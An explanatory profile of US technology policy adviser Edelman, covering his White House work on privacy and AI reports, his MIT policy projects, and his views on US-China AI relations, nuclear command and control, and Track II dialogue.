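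In July 2020 the court annulled the European decision behind Privacy Shield. The judges found that American surveillance law still allowed more collection than strictly necessary, that Europeans could not enforce their rights in an American court, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies. More than 5,000 companies immediately lost their legal basis for transfers. A new arrangement, with tighter limits on surveillance and a special review court, took effect in 2023.

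The Commerce Department led the American negotiators. Edelman was reportedly involved in Privacy Shield, but the accounts give no details of his role. He discussed it in public in September 2016. His portfolio included online privacy and technology trade, so he probably coordinated the agencies, but it is unclear which parts of the agreement he influenced, if any. The court objected mainly to surveillance law, which the NEC did not control.

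### Big data in 2014

Snowden's disclosures also led to the administration's first long study of automated decisions. In January 2014 Obama gave his counsellor John Podesta 90 days to examine how collecting and analysing very large amounts of data would affect privacy. Podesta's group published *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values* on 1 May.

The group went beyond privacy and warned that such analysis could undermine long-standing civil rights protections in housing, credit, employment, health and education. This can happen even when a company doesn't intend to discriminate. One example was Street Bump, an app in Boston that used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to find potholes. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to own smartphones, so the city could have ended up sending repair crews mainly to younger and richer neighbourhoods. Boston avoided this by first giving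 the app to its own road inspectors, who drove throughout the city.

Podesta's group made six main recommendations. One was that civil rights and consumer protection agencies should hire more technical experts so they could detect and investigate discriminatory effects. The others dealt with consumer privacy, data breaches, students' data, privacy rights for foreigners and the law on government access to e-mail. In 2016, Congress partly acted on the recommendation about foreigners by giving citizens of allied countries some rights to sue over the misuse of their data.

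The Leigh Bureau, an agency that books Edelman as a speaker, says he co-authored "the United States' first Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy" in 2014. His co-authorship is plausible, because privacy was in his job title and two of the five officials who signed the report, John Holdren and Jeffrey Zients, ran the two offices he worked for. But the agency's description is misleading, because the report was a policy review about data and privacy, not a national AI strategy. The government published its first national strategic plan for AI research in October 2016. Some of the 2014 review's concerns, especially discrimination by automated systems, later became central to AI policy, which may explain the agency's description.

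### The AI reports of 2016

On the same day as the research plan, the administration released a broader report with 23 recommendations, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report called for regulators to adapt existing rules, such as those for cars and aircraft, before writing new ones for AI in general. It asked agencies that used AI to make important decisions about people to test whether the systems worked and were fair. It also called for the government to fund long-term research and teach ethics to people studying AI. It said that worries about a superintelligent general AI should have little effect on policy at the time.

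Terah Lyons, a former OSTP adviser, explained in Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* that while working on the October report, she and her colleagues saw that automation's effects on workers needed separate study. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, appeared in December and cited estimates that 9% to 47% of jobs were at risk over the next decade or two. Low-paid workers were the most exposed, since 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation.

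The report recommended investing in AI for its benefits, preparing people for new kinds of work, and helping those who lost their jobs. It called for more apprenticeships and retraining, stronger unemployment insurance, and a higher minimum wage. It also suggested wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a worker has to take a lower-paid job.

There is little evidence that Edelman worked on the 2016 reports. The NEC was one of five White House offices behind the December report, and he led its technology team, so he probably at least commented on drafts. But his White House biography does not list AI among his subjects, and the biographies that credit him with shaping AI policy do not specify which of these reports he worked on. Lyons, who co-wrote the December report, does not mention him in an interview, but the interview was short, so the omission means little.

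She described that report as a "layup" for the next administration. Edelman told the Yale Daily News in January 2017 that he and his team were focused on the handover and wanted the new officials to have all the information they needed. Two months later the new treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said the loss of jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen".

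## What has he done and argued at MIT since 2017?

Two months after leaving the White House, Edelman joined MIT to direct a new Project on Technology, the Economy, and National Security (TENS). The project is part of the Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI) at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Daniel Weitzner, a former White House deputy chief technology officer, founded and directs IPRI. In CSAIL's hiring announcement, *Former White House adviser to lead new cybersecurity project at MIT*, Weitzner said IPRI's goal was to develop technically sound policy options for governments. TENS would contribute seminars, publications and a group of experts on subjects such as cybersecurity, privacy, AI and self-driving cars.

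In a May 2019 interview with the MIT Center for International Studies, Edelman said that MIT's laboratories already produced plenty of policy-relevant research, but that researchers struggled to explain it to the people who could use it. He wanted TENS to bring the two groups together, something he said was missing when he worked in government ten years earlier. He also advised researchers not to chase headlines, because companies often move faster than basic research.

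His title has varied. insideHPC's *May 6-7* (2021) listed him as IPRI's director of public policy, and the AI Policy Forum (2022) listed him as director of TENS. His Brookings profile calls him the "IPRI Distinguished Fellow". He probably holds the fellowship and the TENS directorship together, since a 2025 speaker biography lists both and Brookings still called him TENS director in July 2026. He also has appointments in CSAIL and the Center for International Studies, but none of these titles is a professorship.

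MIT's Seminar XXI, a programme for national security professionals, says he also teaches in the electrical engineering and computer science department, but his biographies don't name his courses. The department's internet policy course best matches his interests, though its published materials don't mention him. In the AI class described in MIT's *Week 6* (2021), students played transport regulators deciding whether to allow driverless delivery vehicles, driverless lorries or delivery drones. They could approve a product, approve it with conditions, allow only testing or refuse it, and they had to give public-interest reasons for their decision.

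### The AI Policy Congress

IPRI and another MIT programme, the Quest for Intelligence, held the first MIT AI Policy Congress on 15 January 2019. Edelman outlined the concept and agenda. According to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*, the 25 speakers included two former White House chiefs of staff. Most of the seven panels listed in MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress* covered one area, such as transport, health care or criminal justice, and started from a practical question. The transport panel had to consider how safe a self-driving car should be and who should decide, and the defence panel whether arms control can work for technology that is partly open source.

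In his closing remarks, Edelman wondered whether "AI governance" was the right frame. Medicine, transport and criminal justice have very different bodies of law, and he thought that before long all governance might deal with AI in some way. One exchange that day supports him. Someone worried that insurers would use AI to predict who will fall ill and then refuse to cover them. Jason Furman, who had chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, answered that the best remedy was to ban insurers from refusing people because of existing conditions. Such a ban works however the insurer makes its prediction, so it doesn't require a law about AI.

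The approach works less well when many industries depend on the same system. If a hospital, a bank and a carmaker all build on one company's model, each regulator oversees only its own industry, and none is responsible for the model itself. By 2022, organisers of the AI Policy Forum, the congress's successor at MIT, were saying that large "core" models complicated AI audits. The European Union has since passed an AI law that covers many sectors and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

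The congress ran alongside a two-day meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. OECD delegates spent half a day training and testing a neural network. An OECD expert group also presented draft principles for AI, which it had begun writing before the meeting. In May 2019 the OECD's governing council adopted the final version, which 42 countries, including the United States, endorsed. Under the principles, which are not legally binding, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it.

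Edelman's 2025 biography calls him lead organiser of the "annual" AI Policy Congress, but MIT appears to have held it only once. The AI Policy Forum followed in 2020, and MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Forum* presents it as the next major step after the congress. The forum held public symposiums in 2021 and 2022. Dan Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's computing college, chaired it, and Edelman co-chaired its task force on mobility.

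### Jobs, Congress and Trump's first AI order

Before he started at MIT, Edelman discussed automation in the March 2017 interview the Daily Herald reprinted. He rejected the idea that displaced workers should all learn to code. He preferred the model of TechHire, an Obama programme in which employers name the exact skills they need, a community college or similar school teaches them, and the city government helps run the scheme. For instance, a hotel chain needs people to maintain its Wi-Fi, a job that doesn't require a four-year degree. He admitted he had no answer for people who could not or would not move to where the jobs were.

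Edelman could imagine a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to automation, like the existing one for workers who lose theirs to trade. He was doubtful about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Most American social programmes help only people in need, and he thought supporters of a basic income had not answered economists who objected to giving money to people who don't need it.

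In the 2019 interview, the MIT Center for International Studies asked him to grade the government. He said none of his MIT students would be happy with the grade he would give Congress for understanding technology policy, although a handful of members had begun to take the subject seriously. He was kinder to Donald Trump's first executive order on AI, signed that February. He accepted that it contained no new money and lacked detail, but he had written half a dozen similar documents and knew how hard it was to get a president to sign one. He also credited the administration with seeking international agreement on AI, and less than three weeks after the interview it endorsed the OECD principles. He said the real grade would have to wait for results.

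### AI and nuclear weapons

Edelman's recent writing and talks on AI are mostly about China. He is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center. In *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a set of short essays Brookings published around mid-2025, he describes a case in which fear of AI may have made the two countries a little safer.

About five years earlier, he wrote, serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing each came close to believing that the other side was putting AI on or near the nuclear button, even though experts knew that the AI of the time was brittle and hard to explain. Edelman compares this to an AI system's hallucination: people combined the worst features of a new technology with the worst they could imagine of a rival, and felt they had to plan for the result. Such a belief can do harm even if it is false, because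 a government that expects a machine to launch against it may keep its own missiles readier to fire.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Edelman admits that this is common sense, but finds it striking that relations were bad enough for two presidents to need to say it. China had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear posture, but worry about AI seemed to have made it slightly more willing to talk. The subject was too new to have established customs, so the two sides could work from a shared interest before the fears had shaped policy. Experts had also kept talking unofficially during a period without formal contact.

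Edelman thinks the method could be used again, perhaps for quantum computing or synthetic biology. Experts from both countries first work out what the technology actually does, which removes some of the myths. They then help their governments find a commitment both can make, which becomes the start of a norm. But Edelman took part in the unofficial talks, so he is partly assessing his own work. He also doesn't show that the presidents would have failed to agree without the talks.

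In the same collection, Patricia Kim agrees that neither power wants an uncontrolled escalation, but she thinks carrying out and verifying the pledge will matter far more than the words. This is the strongest objection, and Chinese experts support it. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) list verification and a lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to going further. Sun also says a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. Kim describes the pledge as keeping AI out of those systems altogether, but the presidents promised only that a human would make the decision.

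Requiring a human decision may not be enough protection. In June 2026 Edelman warned of "automation bias", the tendency to assume the system must know better. He recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. If an officer in the same position trusted the machine, both governments would still have kept their promise, because a human would have made the decision.

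Nicol Turner Lee was more pessimistic. She wrote that cooperation on AI now seemed far out of reach, since Vice President JD Vance had called the competition an "arms race". She was at least partly wrong about talks, because Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI.

### Is there a race?

In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), recorded with his colleagues Ryan Hass and Kyle Chan, Edelman called the idea of an AI race a quick quip, though members of Trump's cabinet still describe AI as a contest that the United States must win. He thinks American politicians mostly use the race to justify policies they already favour, because the country does well when it has a competitor. He said the idea has deeper political and economic roots in China.

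His main reason is that the two countries have different goals. Leading American companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental task a person can. Edelman takes his account of China largely from Chan (2026), who told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and do not have AGI as their goal. Edelman added that no one will announce AGI's arrival, and that some people could argue a form of it already exists. He thinks power comes from spreading AI through an economy. A model can score 100 on every test and still change little if it stays in a laboratory or costs too much.

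The contrast may be too simple. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying calls AGI a matter of "paramount strategic importance". He is a scholar and does not set policy, but Chinese strategists are evidently thinking about AGI.

Cost is a large part of Edelman's case. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines. He compared a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe. American companies have told him privately that they are uneasy about Chinese models but use them anyway, because the models cost about 5% as much as American ones and simple work doesn't require the best system. He sees a precedent in 5G mobile networks, which the United States built widely while security officials despaired at depending on foreign hardware.

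He also worries about electricity. American data centres wait a long time for new power to reach the grid, while China has more spare capacity and is building faster. US limits on chip exports have pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. He said AI could spread very quickly if those engineers cut the energy needed to run a model to 1% of the American level. He wondered whether these limits had strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted a fully domestic chip industry, though he conceded that nobody may ever know.

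Edelman has business interests close to these subjects. His Brookings profile lists him as a venture partner at Anzu Partners, a partner at Catalyst•Wayfare, a board member of the Fusion Industry Association and the Freedom Forum, president of the Institute for Education, and founder of a firm that advises technology companies on geopolitical and cybersecurity risks. The fusion post is relevant to his calls for breakthroughs in steady, carbon-free power.

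The best argument for the race, which is narrower than the cabinet's, is that being first by a few months could matter a great deal for some abilities. Chan made this point in the same conversation, saying it would be bad for the United States if China were first to have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and could test it on American defences. He also said that export controls do slow Chinese laboratories in the short term, even if they encourage self-reliance later. Edelman agreed with much of this. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier, and he named a few critical security uses as exceptions to his emphasis on ordinary adoption. So he objects mainly to describing the whole relationship between the two countries as a race, and much less to the idea that the United States should stay ahead in certain fields.

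Asked which country would lead in innovation, Edelman chose the United States, citing foreign talent, investment and the freedom to release a model without prior review. That freedom may already be shrinking. Three weeks later, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in Tech Policy Press that the government had set up a de facto licensing regime for American models.

Edelman expects AI to help defenders as well as attackers, since most organisations have poor software and no first-rate expert to fix it. He thinks the greater danger is an ordinary military accident. For example, an air-defence system that uses some AI might shoot down a plane. Neither government could quickly explain what happened, each would suspect the other of fielding faulty technology, and officers would have less time to decide than they once had. He took some comfort from the history of cyber conflict. People had predicted that governments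 would have to make every decision at network speed, but the United States still mostly chooses when and how to respond, often by non-cyber means.

### Track II and an agency for AI

Edelman favors talking before a crisis to reduce that danger. Since October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security, in which former officials and scholars meet without speaking for their governments. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, and each side had published reports on AI terminology. A shared vocabulary helps because two governments can sign the same sentence about "human control" and mean different things by it.

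He described the work that summer in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation with Hass at a United Nations conference on AI and security. He said the dialogue had lasted because of mutual interest, not mutual trust. Both governments fear that terrorists or other private groups will use AI for hacking or to make biological weapons, and both fear drifting into a war neither wants. He also found it significant that officials in Beijing now admit technology is moving faster than their government can.

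Hass raised the sceptics' question of why people outside government should be able to advance such talks at all. Edelman answered that serving officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, and that outsiders can try out ideas that governments remain free to disown. He compared this with the UN expert groups on cybersecurity, in which he said he had been involved for years. But a government that can disown an idea concedes nothing by letting its experts discuss it, and China's participants may have little room to depart from official policy.

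Hass called the Biden administration's one attempt at official talks, in May 2024, "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. In the collection from Xiao and colleagues, Sun describes the same meeting as a cautious but meaningful step. Both may be right, since the presidents made their nuclear statement six months later. For the new round, Hass thought the most pressing issues were AI-enabled hacking and threats to critical infrastructure. Edelman added the danger that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, but he called it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss anything so sensitive.

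Some delegates in Geneva wanted a global body instead, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Edelman could see the appeal, particularly for poorer countries that feel they have no say in the AI rules they are given. But he expects international organisations to be even slower than governments. Intergovernmental bodies also usually leave out companies and campaigners, even though private companies, with help from universities, invented most of AI. The United States had defended the Internet Governance Forum on similar grounds in 2010. Edelman would give international bodies a part in overlapping layers of governance, but give priority to the talks between Washington and Beijing.

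The case for an agency is that it could check whether countries keep their promises, which neither the 2024 statement nor a Track II dialogue can do. The IAEA can inspect uranium and large plants, but Kim points out that AI needs neither and is much harder to monitor. A new agency would therefore first have to find something its inspectors could count.
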